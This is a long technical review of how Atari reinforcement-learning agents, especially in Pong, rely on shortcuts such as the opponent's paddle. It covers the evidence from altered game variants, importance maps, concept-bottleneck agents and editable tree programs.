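However, removing something does not always make a game easier. Without the shields in Space Invaders, the player is more exposed. In Seaquest, an edit that removes all enemies also removes the points for shooting them, so the only reward left comes from rescuing six divers. PPO agents failed to improve when trained on this variant, though they learned to play every other variant in the same set of additional experiments. Researchers should therefore check with human players whether an edit simplifies a game, as Blüml and colleagues did for 15 games.

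The edits can also produce situations that the original program never would. When an edit removes the enemies from Seaquest, stray projectiles sometimes still appear and kill the player, and HackAtari's developers say in their list of edits that they have found no fix. Another edit straightens the winding river that the player flies along in River Raid. The game still places objects to fit the original river, so the player may be unable to reach some of them. An agent that scores badly in these variants may have run into a fault in the edit.

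No one has reported such a fault in Lazy Enemy, but it creates unfamiliar images. In the original game, the opponent's paddle doesn't stay frozen while the ball crosses the court. The unfamiliar images alone could confuse an agent. Neuwirth and Riley raised the same alternative explanation for their own results.

Delfosse and colleagues checked that the variant was playable by training new PPO and C51 agents on Lazy Enemy from the start. These agents learned to win, so the edit had not made the game impossible. But they had seen the motionless paddle throughout their training, so their success cannot explain why an agent trained on the original game would fail.

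## The Pong finding of 2024: agents follow the opponent's paddle

Delfosse and colleagues released their paper on concept bottlenecks in January 2024 and presented it later that year at the machine learning conference NeurIPS. They had built an agent whose decisions a person can read, and they noticed that in Pong it compared the vertical positions of the two paddles. To test how much this mattered, they made the opponent's paddle invisible. Their agents, which normally beat the opponent comfortably, then did no better than random button presses.

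Later tests kept the opponent's paddle visible but stopped it from moving, and most agents still lost heavily. In *HackAtari*, Delfosse and colleagues conclude that Pong agents rely heavily on the opponent's position instead of the ball's. The tests are good evidence that most agents depend on the paddle, but weaker evidence that they ignore the ball, because an agent could use both.

### Why the paddle works as a cue

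The opponent's paddle follows the ball with a small delay, so its height is nearly the same as the ball's. Delfosse and colleagues ran a random player for 100,000 frames and recorded both heights on every tenth frame. The correlation was 99.6%, where 100% would mean that a straight-line formula could give one height exactly from the other. Two other measures, which compare only the order of the heights, gave 99.5% and 96.4%.

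A correlation is not a distance, but it allows a rough estimate. The agent's paddle can move over a range of 156 pixels. If the ball's height were spread evenly over the same range, its standard deviation would be about 45 pixels, and a prediction from the opponent's paddle would typically miss by

√(1 − 0.996²) × 45 ≈ 4 pixels

The agent's paddle is 16 pixels tall, so an agent that centred its paddle on the predicted height would usually hit the ball.

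The cue is probably less accurate in a good agent's games than in a random player's. A good agent wins points with shots that the opponent can't reach in time, so the opponent's paddle must be some way from the ball on those shots. But this happens mostly when the ball is far from the agent and the position of the agent's own paddle matters little.

The paddle may also be a more reliable sign of where to go because, as Delfosse and colleagues point out, the ball can flicker on the screen. Neuwirth and Riley had a similar problem with vanishing balls in their home-made version of the game. But flicker is a less convincing explanation for the agent that prompted the discovery, because that agent received a list of objects instead of an image. OCAtari, which supplied the list, can read the ball's position from memory whether or not the ball is on the screen. Perhaps both cues led to the same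 rewards and training happened to settle on the paddle.

The invented heights below show how Lazy Enemy separates the two cues. The ball rises as it travels towards the agent, whose paddle is at 80 in every row.

| Ball | Opponent, original game | Opponent, Lazy Enemy | Move that matches the ball | Move that matches the opponent, original game | Move that matches the opponent, Lazy Enemy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
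| 60 | 57 | 57 | down | down | down |
| 100 | 97 | 57 | up | up | **down** |
| 140 | 137 | 57 | up | up | **down** |

In the original game, both rules always choose the same move. In Lazy Enemy, the opponent stays at 57 after hitting the ball, so an agent that matches the opponent's height goes down while the ball goes up. The rules still agree when the ball travels almost straight across the screen, because it arrives at about the height it left from. An agent that only matched the opponent would therefore still return some shots.

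### The hidden opponent

Delfosse and colleagues trained their agents with PPO on the original game for 20 million frames, about four days of continuous play. They repeated the training with three random seeds, which set the network's starting state and the chance events in training. They kept the best version from each run and played 20 games with it. The pixel agents won by 16.4 points on average, and the object-based agents by about 17. A random player loses by 20.7.

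They then tested the same agents on a variant they call NoEnemy, in which the opponent is invisible but plays as usual. The pixel and object-based agents all fell to the level of random play. Delfosse and colleagues report the same result for a DQN agent, so the weakness is not limited to PPO.

Hiding the opponent's paddle doesn't change how the ball moves or how well the opponent reaches it. An agent that relied on a kill shot, or that repeated a fixed series of moves regardless of the opponent, could still win. Neither habit therefore explains why hiding the paddle would ruin an agent's play.

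A good player has good reason to watch the opponent's paddle, because it helps them aim the ball away from it. An agent that watched the paddle only for this purpose would aim badly in NoEnemy but still return the ball. Rallies would last longer, and the score might be closer to even. A score near −20 means the agent was missing the ball.

Delfosse and colleagues also trained an object-based agent with the opponent removed from its input, and it played both the original game and NoEnemy well. The ball and the agent's own paddle evidently provide enough information.

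The researchers also tried the motionless paddle, which they call LazyEnemy. According to *HackAtari*, both changes left agents unable to catch the ball. Scores from later tests suggest that this claim is too strong for the motionless paddle, because agents lost badly against it but still won a fair number of points.

### Why importance maps were misleading

Researchers already had a tool that seemed suited to finding such problems, the importance map or saliency map, which colours the parts of an image that most affect a network's output. Greydanus and colleagues made theirs by blurring one patch of the image at a time. Some other methods calculate how much the output would change if each pixel changed slightly. Others trace the output back through the network, dividing it among the inputs at each layer.

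The maps that Delfosse and colleagues reproduce for DQN agents playing Pong highlight the ball and both paddles, but the agent couldn't return the ball when the opponent was hidden. Because a person would also pay attention to those three objects, the maps make it easy to conclude that the agent watches the ball and tries to send it past the opponent.

Quite different rules can produce the same map, because a map shows that an object matters but not what the agent uses it for. One agent might move to the ball's height and use the opponent's paddle to decide where to aim. Another might move to the opponent's height and use the ball's horizontal position only to time its shot. Changing any of the three objects would affect either agent's next move, so a map would highlight all three in both cases.

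Delfosse and colleagues say their result casts doubt on whether such maps are faithful to the network and whether they are detailed enough. The doubt about detail is better supported. The maps highlighted the opponent's paddle, which did turn out to matter, but people explained the highlighting incorrectly.

A more careful kind of map would not fully solve this problem. In *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025) replace the coloured picture with a number for each object. They add up the importance of each object's pixels, then average the result over 50 images. The images stay the same throughout training, so any change in the numbers must come from a change in the network. The team applies this method to four algorithms, including PPO and DQN, on Pong and three other Atari games.

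In Pong, a record of this kind could show when in training the opponent's paddle starts to matter, or whether it matters more to one algorithm than another. Comparing the paddle's importance score with the ball's would be riskier, because importance maps are sensitive to an object's size, colour and edges, and the paddle is much bigger than the ball. Beylier and colleagues reduce this problem by comparing the same objects under different conditions.

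Beylier and colleagues say that the numbers "cannot establish whether attended features are functionally used by the policy", and they combine the numbers with tests of the agents' behaviour. Such tests have been rare. In a 2020 study that Beylier's team cites, Atrey and colleagues found that researchers had experimentally verified only 7% of the claims they based on such maps.

### Tests with a motionless opponent

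*HackAtari* gives the first detailed scores for Lazy Enemy. Delfosse and colleagues trained some PPO agents on the original game and others on Lazy Enemy, for 10 million frames and again with three random seeds. They compared these agents with people and a random player.

| Player | Original game | Lazy Enemy |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, trained on the original game | 16.0 | −12.6 |
| PPO, trained on Lazy Enemy | not reported | 18.1 |
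| People | −13.7 | −12.2 |
| Random player | not reported | −20.1 |

The agents trained on the original game scored almost 29 points lower on Lazy Enemy, while those trained on Lazy Enemy won easily.

However, a score of −12.6 means losing by about 21–8, while the random player wins only about one point per game, so the agents were still returning some balls. This does not prove that they were following the ball, because an agent that matched the opponent's height would still return the flatter shots, and an opponent that starts moving late may miss more often.

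The agents and the people scored about equally well on Lazy Enemy, so the agents' failure lies in how far they fell from their scores on the original game. People improved by 1.5 points, which is small given that the reported spread is 6.4 and the average may cover as few as three people. They were not experts, since they lost the original game by almost 14 points, while the usual reference score for a professional player is a win by 14.6. Their results suggest only that Lazy Enemy is not noticeably harder for a beginner than the original game.

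Blüml and colleagues ran a broader test in 2025, with agents from six algorithms. Two of these are newer variants of DQN. One, i-DQN, learns a chain of value estimates, each the target for the next, and the other, MDQN, adjusts the rewards to make training more stable. The team trained the PPO agents themselves but took the rest from collections that other researchers had published, so an oddity in one group's training is unlikely to explain the results.

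The scores below are averages of the middle half of the results from 30 games, which limits the influence of unusually good or bad games. The ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals.

| Agent | Original game | Lazy Enemy |
|---|---|---|
| DQN | 19 (17 to 19) | −15 (−17 to −12) |
| MDQN | 20 (18 to 20) | −16 (−18 to −12) |
| i-DQN | 19 (19 to 20) | −18 (−19 to −17) |
| C51 | 5 (4 to 6) | −13 (−15 to −8) |
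| PPO | 18 (14 to 19) | −15 (−17 to −13) |
| IMPALA | 9 (7 to 11) | 6 (1 to 10) |

Five of the six agents went from winning to losing heavily. The PPO agents did slightly worse on Lazy Enemy than those in *HackAtari*, even though they had trained for 200 million frames, 20 times as many.

IMPALA is the exception. Its score fell by only 3 points, and the two intervals overlap, so it may not have become worse at all. Its lower score in the original game probably doesn't explain the small drop, because C51 scored even lower there and still fell by 18 points.

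Blüml and colleagues suggest several reasons why IMPALA copes better with altered games in general, including its correction for outdated experience, its collection of data from many copies of the game, and its smoother updates. They have not tested these separately. IMPALA's network may also help, since they say in the main text that it was more complex than the other agents' networks. In the appendix, however, they say the PPO agents had an IMPALA-style network too. If the appendix is correct, that type of network is not enough to prevent the problem, because PPO fell by 33 points.

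They also had to test IMPALA with different software. The edits probably worked there, since IMPALA's scores on altered versions of Kangaroo and Bank Heist fell to zero.

### Could the agents just have been confused?

Both ways of altering the opponent create situations the agents never met in training, so the objection Neuwirth and Riley raised to their own results applies here too. An agent might fail simply because the picture is unfamiliar, even if it normally finds the ball by looking at it.

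The two tests have different weaknesses. Hiding the opponent removes an object from the picture but doesn't change how the opponent plays. Stopping the paddle keeps the object in the picture but may change the shots that come back, because the opponent starts moving late. So neither a missing object nor unfamiliar shots can explain both results, but general confusion could, since both inputs are new to the agent.

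The object-based agents provide stronger evidence. They receive the ball's coordinates as numbers instead of processing an image, so they cannot have failed because the picture looked odd or the ball was hard to find. They still dropped to the level of random play when the opponent disappeared. Delfosse and colleagues had a specific reason to expect this result, because they had already seen such an agent base a decision on the distance between the paddles. Their explanation therefore deserves more weight than one devised after seeing the scores.

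Even this is not conclusive, because an agent whose input normally includes the opponent's coordinates has to receive something in their place. If the software fills in zeros, for example, that may be equivalent to putting the paddle in the corner of the screen. Such an extreme value might make a network fail badly even if it normally gave the paddle only a little weight. Delfosse and colleagues are also fairly cautious about the readable decision, which they take to suggest that the agent ignores the ball "at least to a certain degree".

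IMPALA won against a motionless paddle even though it had never trained on such images, so a motionless paddle does not confuse every pixel agent. This result does not explain why the other agents lost, because IMPALA may not use the opponent's paddle to find the ball, or it may use it a little but have a network that tolerates unusual images better than theirs do.

A control test could help separate these possibilities. Researchers could add something equally unfamiliar but uninformative to the picture, such as a motionless bar behind the opponent, and leave the opponent's paddle moving as usual. If DQN and PPO still won, unfamiliarity alone would be a poor explanation for their collapse on Lazy Enemy.

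An agent that wins by 18 or 19 points probably gets some of its information from the ball. Delfosse and colleagues explain that a player has to hit the ball with the outer 3 pixels at either end of the paddle to send it off at a steep angle. The opponent easily returns flatter shots. By the rough estimate above, the opponent's paddle indicates the ball's height only to within about 4 pixels, which is not precise enough for an agent to reliably choose which end of its own paddle hits the ball. The agent could also work out a more exact height from how the opponent's paddle has been moving, since the delay follows a regular pattern.

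The most plausible account is that most agents use the opponent's paddle as their main guide to where to move and use the ball for finer adjustments, if they use it at all. The published scores do not establish how much the agents rely on each.

### Strong players that model the ball poorly

*Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (Lu, Xia and colleagues, July 2026) supports the idea that an agent can win at Pong without having learned much about the ball. The researchers examined five agents that learn a world model, a network that predicts what the game will look like after each action. Such an agent does much of its practice inside the model instead of in the real game.

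Lu and colleagues first let a separate PPO agent play inside each finished model. In some cases the ball vanished, reversed direction for no reason or passed through a paddle. The original agents had not exposed these faults, because each had learned together with its model and its games looked consistent. The PPO agent reached situations that the model handled badly.

The researchers then froze each model, trained a new agent entirely inside it, and tested that agent in the real game.

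| Type of agent | Original agent | New agent trained inside the frozen model |
|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | −5.5 | −20.9 |
| DIAMOND | 19.7 | −9.6 |
| TWISTER | 17.7 | −13.3 |
| Simulus | 20.8 | −11.6 |
| STORM | 18.7 | −21.0 |

Four of the original agents were strong players, but none of the frozen models was accurate enough to train another one. (These figures come from a single training run of each agent, with 20 test games.)

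Lu and colleagues suspected that the models had too little incentive to get the ball right. A model usually learns by reducing its average error over the whole picture, and the ball covers very few pixels, so leaving it out costs little. They added a second error term that counts only the ball's pixels:

ball error = sum of squared errors on the ball's pixels / number of those pixels

Because of the division, errors in the ball now matter despite its small size. In separate experiments, new agents trained in the improved models scored 5.8 to 12.0 points higher in the real game for four of the five types. STORM's score stayed at −21, apparently because its model responded poorly to the agent's actions, which a clearer ball would not fix.

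This makes it more plausible that a network could ignore the ball and rely on an easier cue. But DQN and PPO are only loosely comparable. They learn only from rewards and never have to reconstruct the image, so they don't have the same averaging problem. Lu and colleagues also did not test whether their agents use the opponent's paddle. They prepared outlines of the ball and both paddles, but used only the ball outlines in their main experiments.

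### An experiment that could settle the question

The existing tests measure how many points an agent loses. It would be more informative to measure where the agent's paddle goes. Suppose researchers recorded its height each time the ball reached the agent's side, and fitted the formula

agent's height = a + b × ball's height + c × opponent's height

The number b would then measure how closely the agent follows the ball, and c how closely it follows the opponent.

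Recordings of ordinary games are not much use for this, because the two heights are almost the same. Their correlation is 99.6%, which makes the uncertainty in b and c about 11 times as large as it would be if the heights were unrelated. The researchers would have to make the opponent's height independent of the ball's while keeping everything else as normal as possible.

They could do this by editing memory. While the ball travels towards the agent, the software would move the opponent's paddle along a path recorded in a different rally. The paddle would stay visible and move in a familiar way, but its height would be unrelated to the current ball's path. As soon as the agent hit or missed the ball, the software would put the paddle back level with it, so the opponent would return shots as well as before. HackAtari already has a fairly similar variant that adds random movements to the opponent's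 paddle, although those movements may also affect the opponent's returns.

The combination of ball and paddle would still be new to the agent, as in any test that sets the two cues against each other, but the result would no longer depend on the score alone. An agent that follows the opponent would have c near 1 and b near 0, and its paddle would predictably go to the wrong place. An agent that follows the ball would have b near 1 and c near 0. If the strange combination merely confused the agent, both numbers would be near 0 and its misses would have no clear pattern.

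Lazy Enemy could be used to partly answer this question without any new edit. OCAtari can record the positions of the ball and both paddles, so researchers could check whether the losing agents wait at the height where the opponent stopped. If the agents usually do, confusion would be a poor explanation for their losses.

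## Concept bottlenecks as a way to find and remove the shortcut, 2024

Delfosse and colleagues first noticed the Pong shortcut in a readable agent called a SCoBot, short for Successive Concept Bottleneck Agent. A SCoBot turns the screen into a list of named objects, calculates quantities such as distances and speeds from that list, and chooses its action from those quantities alone. A person can look up which quantities led to an action and remove one if the agent seems to be misusing it.

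In Pong, the concept bottleneck was enough to find the shortcut and train an agent without it. But people can still misinterpret a readable agent, and removing the opponent from the input addresses only one of the two habits found in earlier work on Pong.

### Concept bottleneck models

An ordinary image classifier goes straight from pixels to an answer, and the numbers inside it have no agreed meaning. A concept bottleneck model splits the task in two:

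image → concepts → answer

The first part of a concept bottleneck model estimates a set of quantities, called concepts, that people have chosen and named in advance. The second part receives only those estimates. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) applied this design to grading knee arthritis and identifying bird species. A concept might be whether a knee has bone spurs, or the colour of a bird's wing.

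If a model reports bone spurs where a doctor sees none, the doctor can correct that value and check whether the grade changes. Researchers call this a concept intervention. It helps only if the grade depends on the concepts as labelled, which nothing guarantees. When both parts train together, the concept estimates can come to carry extra information. For instance, a model might give a 71% chance of bone spurs for one kind of picture and 74% for another, and the second part could learn to use the difference. *Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes this problem, called information leakage, as a known weakness of the original method. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) reports the more basic fault that the learned concepts did not correspond to anything meaningful in the images.

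Interventions can help expose such faults. *Concept Labels Are Not Enough* (2025) points out that a model that bypasses its concepts should respond less when someone changes them. The altered versions of Pong are based on the same reasoning.

Leakage is a smaller worry in the experiments of Delfosse and colleagues, because their concepts come from OCAtari and fixed formulas. But the Pong shortcut can occur without leakage. The height of the opponent's paddle is a correct and properly labelled concept, and the agent's use of it is visible. A bottleneck lets a person name the information an agent uses, but the person still has to decide whether the agent should use it.

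### From the screen to an action

Most work on concept bottlenecks had dealt with the properties of single objects. A game also requires relations between objects, since the ball's height means little to a Pong player who doesn't know the height of their own paddle. SCoBots therefore have one stage for objects and another for relations:

1. Object extraction produces a list of objects with their type, current and previous position, size, colour and orientation. Delfosse and colleagues took this list from OCAtari, though a trained image detector could also supply it.
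2. Relation extraction applies a fixed set of functions to the objects. These include horizontal, vertical and straight-line distance, speed, velocity, the midpoint between two objects, and the point where one object's path comes closest to another object. This stage can also pass an object's own properties through unchanged.
3. A small neural network with two hidden layers of 64 units receives the resulting numbers and learns to choose actions with PPO.
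4. A decision tree that imitates the network replaces it. The tree is a series of yes-or-no tests, each comparing one number with a threshold, and every path through it ends in an action.

Delfosse and colleagues trained a network first because a network is much easier to train by trial and error than a tree. They then turned it into a tree with VIPER, a method that Bastani and colleagues published in 2018. VIPER first fits a tree to the network's choices. The tree then plays, and its mistakes lead it into situations that the network would have avoided. VIPER records what the network would have done there, adds these examples to the old ones and fits a new tree. It repeats this for several rounds. It gives the most weight to situations in which a wrong action would lower the score a lot.

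### One frame of Pong

The invented positions below show what happens to a single frame. The y coordinate increases from the top of the screen downwards, so a smaller y means a higher position.

| Object | Position (x, y) | Previous position |
|---|---|---|
| Ball | (100, 38) | (96, 42) |
| Agent's paddle | (140, 114) | (140, 114) |
| Opponent's paddle | (16, 41) | (16, 44) |

The ball is near the top of the court, still rising, and on its way to the agent. The relation stage turns the list into numbers such as these:

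| Relation | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Vertical distance, ball to agent's paddle | 114 − 38 | 76 |
| Vertical distance, opponent's paddle to agent's paddle | 114 − 41 | 73 |
| Straight-line distance, ball to agent's paddle | √(40² + 76²) | 86 |
| Velocity of the ball | (100 − 96, 38 − 42) | (4, −4) |
| Speed of the ball | √(4² + 4²) | 5.7 |

The network would receive all of these numbers at once and output a probability for each action, while the tree uses only a few of them. The part of the Pong tree that Delfosse and colleagues published contains six tests. Four check whether the vertical distance from the ball to the agent's paddle exceeds a threshold, which is −3, 58, 63 or 72 depending on the test. The fifth checks whether the y-coordinate of the agent's paddle is at most 116, and the sixth checks whether the vertical distance between the two paddles exceeds 8. The invented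 frame passes all six, and the agent moves up.

Moving up is correct here, whichever object the agent follows. If the opponent's paddle were at 110 and everything else stayed the same, the ball would still be 76 pixels above the agent's paddle, so the first five tests would give the same results. But the distance between the paddles would be only 4, so the sixth test would fail and the frame would no longer lead to this instruction to move up.

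### What the tree revealed

The comparison between the paddles led the researchers to look more closely at how the opponent moves, and they found that its paddle follows the ball. An importance map would only have highlighted the opponent, as the maps of Pong agents did. The tree also shows how the opponent's position affects the agent, which moves up when the opponent is higher.

Delfosse and colleagues conclude that the agent is "largely ignoring the ball's position". That conclusion is too strong for the tree they published, because four of its six tests concern the ball. The tree supports a narrower claim, that the opponent's paddle can determine the agent's action even when the ball's position hasn't changed.

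A reader of the tree also has to recognise the test as a problem. Comparing the two paddles can seem reasonable, because a good player watches the opponent in order to aim. Only someone who knows that the opponent's paddle stays close to the ball would see the comparison as a shortcut, and Delfosse and colleagues learned this by watching the game. The tree reduced their search to a handful of comparisons but did not show which one was suspicious.

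A tree that imitates a network may also fail to explain it. In ordinary games, a tree that follows the opponent's paddle can copy almost all the actions of a network that follows the ball, and vice versa. The tree therefore suggests what the network might be doing, but testing that suggestion requires an altered game.

It is also unclear what trees receive in place of a hidden opponent. According to *Interpretable end-to-end Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning agents* (Grandien, Delfosse and Kersting, 2024), the relation stage uses zero whenever an object in a relation is missing. If it treated the invisible opponent as missing, the sixth test in the frame above would fail even though the ball was 76 pixels higher.

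### Removing the opponent

Delfosse and colleagues call their first correction method concept pruning. Before training, a person can delete whole objects, properties such as colour, relation functions, or the use of a function on a particular pair of objects. They can also delete actions that are useless in the game.

The researchers suggest, as an example, that a user could stop the software from calculating the vertical distance between the two paddles. This alone might not remove the shortcut, because a network that still received the height of each paddle could learn to subtract one from the other. In their experiment, the researchers removed the opponent from the list of objects, so the network could not calculate the distance, and then trained a new agent from scratch.

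The corrected agent also coped with the invisible opponent. It won the original game by an average of 17.5 points, compared with 17.2 for the SCoBot that could see the opponent. Delfosse and colleagues show the corrected agent's results on the altered games only in a bar chart, without giving the scores.

However, the corrected agent is almost guaranteed to succeed against an invisible opponent, because its input is the same whether or not the opponent is visible. Lazy Enemy is a somewhat better test, since it may change the opponent's return shots.

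The agent's scores do not drop after pruning, even though it can no longer aim away from its opponent. Delfosse and colleagues explain that it wins by returning steep shots, which this opponent has trouble reaching wherever it starts from. That sounds a lot like the kill shot. Pruning stops the agent from using the opponent's paddle to find the ball, but it may leave the agent even more dependent on shots that work against one particular opponent. Against a person who could return them, an agent that cannot see where its opponent is would be at a real disadvantage.

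### Rewards built from concepts

The second method leaves the input alone and adds to the reward. A person picks some of the concepts and gives each a weight:

extra reward = α₁g₁ + α₂g₂ + α₃g₃ + …

Each g is the current value of a concept, and each α (alpha) is its weight, which is negative for a penalty. The agent receives this sum at every step in addition to the game's own reward.

In Pong, a person might penalize the agent for its vertical distance from the ball, with a weight of −0.001 per pixel. In the frame above, the penalty would be 0.001 × 76 = 0.076. Over 60 steps, an agent that was 20 pixels away on average would lose 60 × 20 × 0.001 = 1.2, more than the single point at stake. If the weight is too large, the agent could learn to prioritize staying level with the ball over winning.

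Delfosse and colleagues used a reward of this kind to help agents that were just starting to learn. They estimate that a beginner hits a winning shot about 3% of the time. The ball has to meet one of the 6 outer pixels of the paddle, which can be anywhere in a range of 156, and the opponent still returns about 22% of these shots:

6/156 × 0.78 ≈ 0.03

That means about 33 attempts per point. At about 60 steps per attempt, the agent would need about 2,000 steps to earn its first reward. A random player needed 2,230 steps in practice. With the extra reward for staying near the ball, a beginner hit a winning shot about every 820 steps.

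They also observed that agents trained with this reward did not rely on the opponent. If so, this would be a better correction than pruning, because the agent could still watch the opponent to aim. But the reward barely distinguishes between following the ball and following the opponent's paddle. By the estimate in the previous section, the paddle gives the ball's height to within about 4 pixels, so an agent that copied it would lose only about 60 × 4 × 0.001 = 0.24 in penalties over 60 steps. Delfosse and colleagues give no scores for these agents on the altered games, so it's hard to say how reliably the method works.

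The numerical evidence for the correction is stronger in Skiing. The game penalizes the agent for time at every step, but penalizes missed gates only at the end of the run. Pixel agents and unguided SCoBots both averaged −23,004, worse than a random player's −17,098.

The researchers first added a reward based on the skier's horizontal distance from the two flags of the next gate. The agent learned to ski to a point between the flags and stop there. They then added a reward for downhill speed, and the agent's score rose to −6,530. With the formula for human-normalized scores, this comes to

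(−6,530 + 17,098) / (−4,336 + 17,098) ≈ 0.83

or 83% of the human reference. (The formulas printed in the paper would reward a larger distance from the ball and the flags, but the text makes clear that the researchers wanted a smaller one.)

In Skiing, unlike in Pong, the agents failed in the original game, so nobody needed a variant to notice the problem. Skiing also shows that a person who writes a reward can create a new loophole. The stationary skier was easy to spot, but an extra reward in Pong could lead to a fault that stayed hidden until somebody altered the game.

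### Results on nine games

Delfosse and colleagues compared SCoBots with pixel agents on nine games. "Guided" SCoBots used pruning and, in some games, an extra reward.

| Game | Unguided SCoBot | Guided SCoBot | Pixel agent | Human reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 5,080 | 5,043 | 2,127 | 8,503 |
| Bowling | 106.6 | 137.4 | 102.2 | 160.7 |
| Boxing | 97.1 | 69.0 | 90.3 | 4.3 |
| Freeway | 32.8 | 32.9 | 33.6 | 29.6 |
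| Kangaroo | 2,777 | 4,050 | 790 | 3,035 |
| Pong | 17.2 | 17.5 | 16.4 | 14.6 |
| Seaquest | 1,055 | 2,411 | 837 | 20,182 |
| Skiing | −23,004 | −6,530 | −23,004 | −4,336 |
| Tennis | 2.4 | 0.0 | −0.9 | −8.3 |

The researchers' claim that SCoBots do at least as well as pixel agents on every game is roughly true if one picks the better SCoBot for each game, but the guided version did clearly worse in Boxing. Pruning is the likely cause. The guided agent received the two fighters' current positions, but the researchers had removed their previous positions, speeds and velocities, so it could not detect how they were moving.

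The pixel agents are also a weak baseline in some games. Pixel agents that the same team trained on an older version of the software, without sticky actions and with rewards cut to 1 or −1, scored 10,433 in Asterix and 13,297 in Kangaroo. The table shows that an agent can learn these games through a bottleneck, but it is weak evidence that objects are a better input than pixels. It also doesn't make clear whether the SCoBots' scores come from the networks or from the trees that imitate them, which can play much worse.

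As Boxing illustrates, a person has to know in advance which concepts an agent will need. Colour is irrelevant in Pong, but in Ms. Pac-Man it distinguishes edible ghosts from dangerous ones. Ms. Pac-Man also has a maze, which the object list can't describe well. Delfosse and colleagues suggest that a language model could be used to generate some of the relations, which would save work. A person would still have to check them, because they could easily include the distance between the paddles.

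To test how much the agents depended on OCAtari's nearly perfect object lists, the researchers added errors to the lists. They gave each object a 5% chance of going undetected or being misidentified, and added random errors to its coordinates with a standard deviation of 3 pixels. Three pixels matter in Pong because the paddle's outer edge is that wide. Networks trained with these errors did about as well as before on every game except Kangaroo. The experiment tested only the networks, so it doesn't show how well the trees would perform with these errors.

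The researchers also removed the relation stage, leaving only the objects' own properties. The networks did noticeably worse on only one of the nine games, Seaquest, because a network can compute distances itself. The trees did worse on six, because a tree that compares one number at a time with a threshold cannot subtract the ball's height from the paddle's. It needs a long series of tests to approximate that distance.

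### Programs that a person can edit

In *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2024) replace the hand-picked relation functions with subtraction alone. Their method, INTERPRETER, starts with a trained network and OCAtari's object coordinates. It discards coordinates that never change, such as the horizontal position of each Pong paddle, and calculates the difference between every pair of remaining coordinates. It then fits ten trees in succession, adding 10,000 steps of play each time, and converts the best one into a short Python program made of if-statements.

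With a limit of 64 nodes (tests and final actions together), these programs matched or beat the original networks on six of eight Atari games. Trees without the differences performed far worse than the networks, consistent with the result for SCoBots without relations.

The program that Kohler and colleagues print for Pong scores 15.5 and has six if-statements, only one of which uses the opponent's height. That test applies when the ball is in roughly the left half of the court and not far below the agent's paddle. Simplified, it looks like this:

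```
if the opponent's paddle is above a certain height:
    move down
else:
    move up
```

This program moves away from the opponent while the ball is on the far side, perhaps to prepare for a shot that crosses the court. Kohler and colleagues treat this as the known Pong shortcut, but an agent that matched the opponent's height would do the opposite. Once the ball is closer, the program relies on the ball's position. In a slightly different analysis, they found that the most important quantity in their Pong program was the vertical distance between the ball and the agent's paddle.

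This shows that "relies on the opponent" can describe quite different rules, and that a person who finds the opponent in a program still has to work out how the program uses it. It doesn't prove that the original network followed the ball, because a tree can copy a network's actions while using a different cue.

Kohler and colleagues corrected the program by replacing the opponent's height with the ball's height in that one line. They report that it then played the original game as well as before and no longer did worse on Lazy Enemy. The edit required no retraining, whereas the corrected SCoBot needed nearly six hours of new training. Because the edit leaves the rest of the program unchanged, it also tests that line more directly than a comparison between two separately trained agents.

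In Seaquest, the agent's program seldom brought the divers it had collected back to the surface. They made a similar edit here, adding one rule that sends the submarine up when a particular diver value is positive. This raised the share of games in which the agent saved at least one diver from 18.6% to 98.5%. In Tennis, a single program could not match the network, so they extracted one program for each side of the net and switched between them. This worked better than a single program of the same total size.

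Short programs can still be hard to understand. One test in the Pong program subtracts the ball's vertical position from its horizontal position, and the result has no obvious meaning in the game. The list of objects also still comes from OCAtari, and Kohler and colleagues point out that an agent cannot learn to manage its oxygen in Seaquest if the list leaves out the oxygen bar.

They also asked 19 machine learning practitioners to compare Pong agents from four methods, including SCoBots. Their own programs received the highest ratings for how easily people could explain, follow and trust them. But according to the questionnaire, participants did "not have to carefully read" the agents' rules before rating them, and nobody had to find the shortcut. The ratings therefore measured only how readable the rules seemed. It would be a much better test of whether readable agents help to give people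 a tree with a known fault and record how many of them find it.

### Starting from pixels

SCoBots and the programs of Kohler and colleagues have an advantage over pixel agents because they receive object positions from the console's memory and don't have to find the objects on the screen. Grandien and colleagues call the comparison unfair for this reason, and built a SCoBot that starts from the image instead.

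Their detector is a neural network that learns to redraw each frame as a background plus separate objects. Extra training terms encourage it to pick out things that move and to describe the same object similarly across frames. The software then sorts the objects into types by similarity and tracks them between frames. The researchers trained it mostly without labels, on about 2,000 short sequences of random play, though they used OCAtari to name the types and specified which part of the screen to search. The remaining stages work as in other SCoBots, except that if-then rules replace the decision tree.

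The table shows average scores for the input settings that gave the best rule-based agent in each game.

| Agent | Pong | Boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Network, objects from OCAtari | 19.0 | 93.0 |
| Rules, objects from OCAtari | 15.0 | 91.2 |
| Network, objects from the screen | 16.8 | 65.0 |
| Rules, objects from the screen | 14.4 | 51.8 |
| Pixel agent | 16.4 | 90.3 |

In Pong, the network that used objects from the screen did as well as the pixel agent, so the complaint about unfairness is weak there. In Boxing, it scored 28 points lower than the network that used OCAtari's objects, so part of SCoBots' strong Boxing result depended on having the fighters' exact positions.

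These figures are also favourable. Grandien and colleagues trained each agent only once and tested it on five games. They tried four combinations of network size and pruning, and the rule-based agent that started from the screen lost at Pong on average in the three combinations not shown in these figures.

The rule-based agent scored 14.4 with the pruned relations and −7.6 with all of them, although the networks it copied in the two cases were the same size and both scored 16.8. The pruned set leaves out the opponent, so the successful agent could not have used the shortcut. Grandien and colleagues did not test it on Lazy Enemy or with a hidden opponent. The unpruned network would also be worth testing there, because their detector often missed the ball, which would give an agent even more reason to watch the opponent's paddle.

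The rules were hard to read. Grandien and colleagues report that there were many, with long lists of conditions, and that several rules with different actions could apply to the same frame. When that happens, the software follows the rule with the highest confidence. A reader can easily find a condition that involves the opponent, but working out how often it changes the agent's move would probably require playing the game and counting.

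## Tests across many games and with human players, 2024 to 2026

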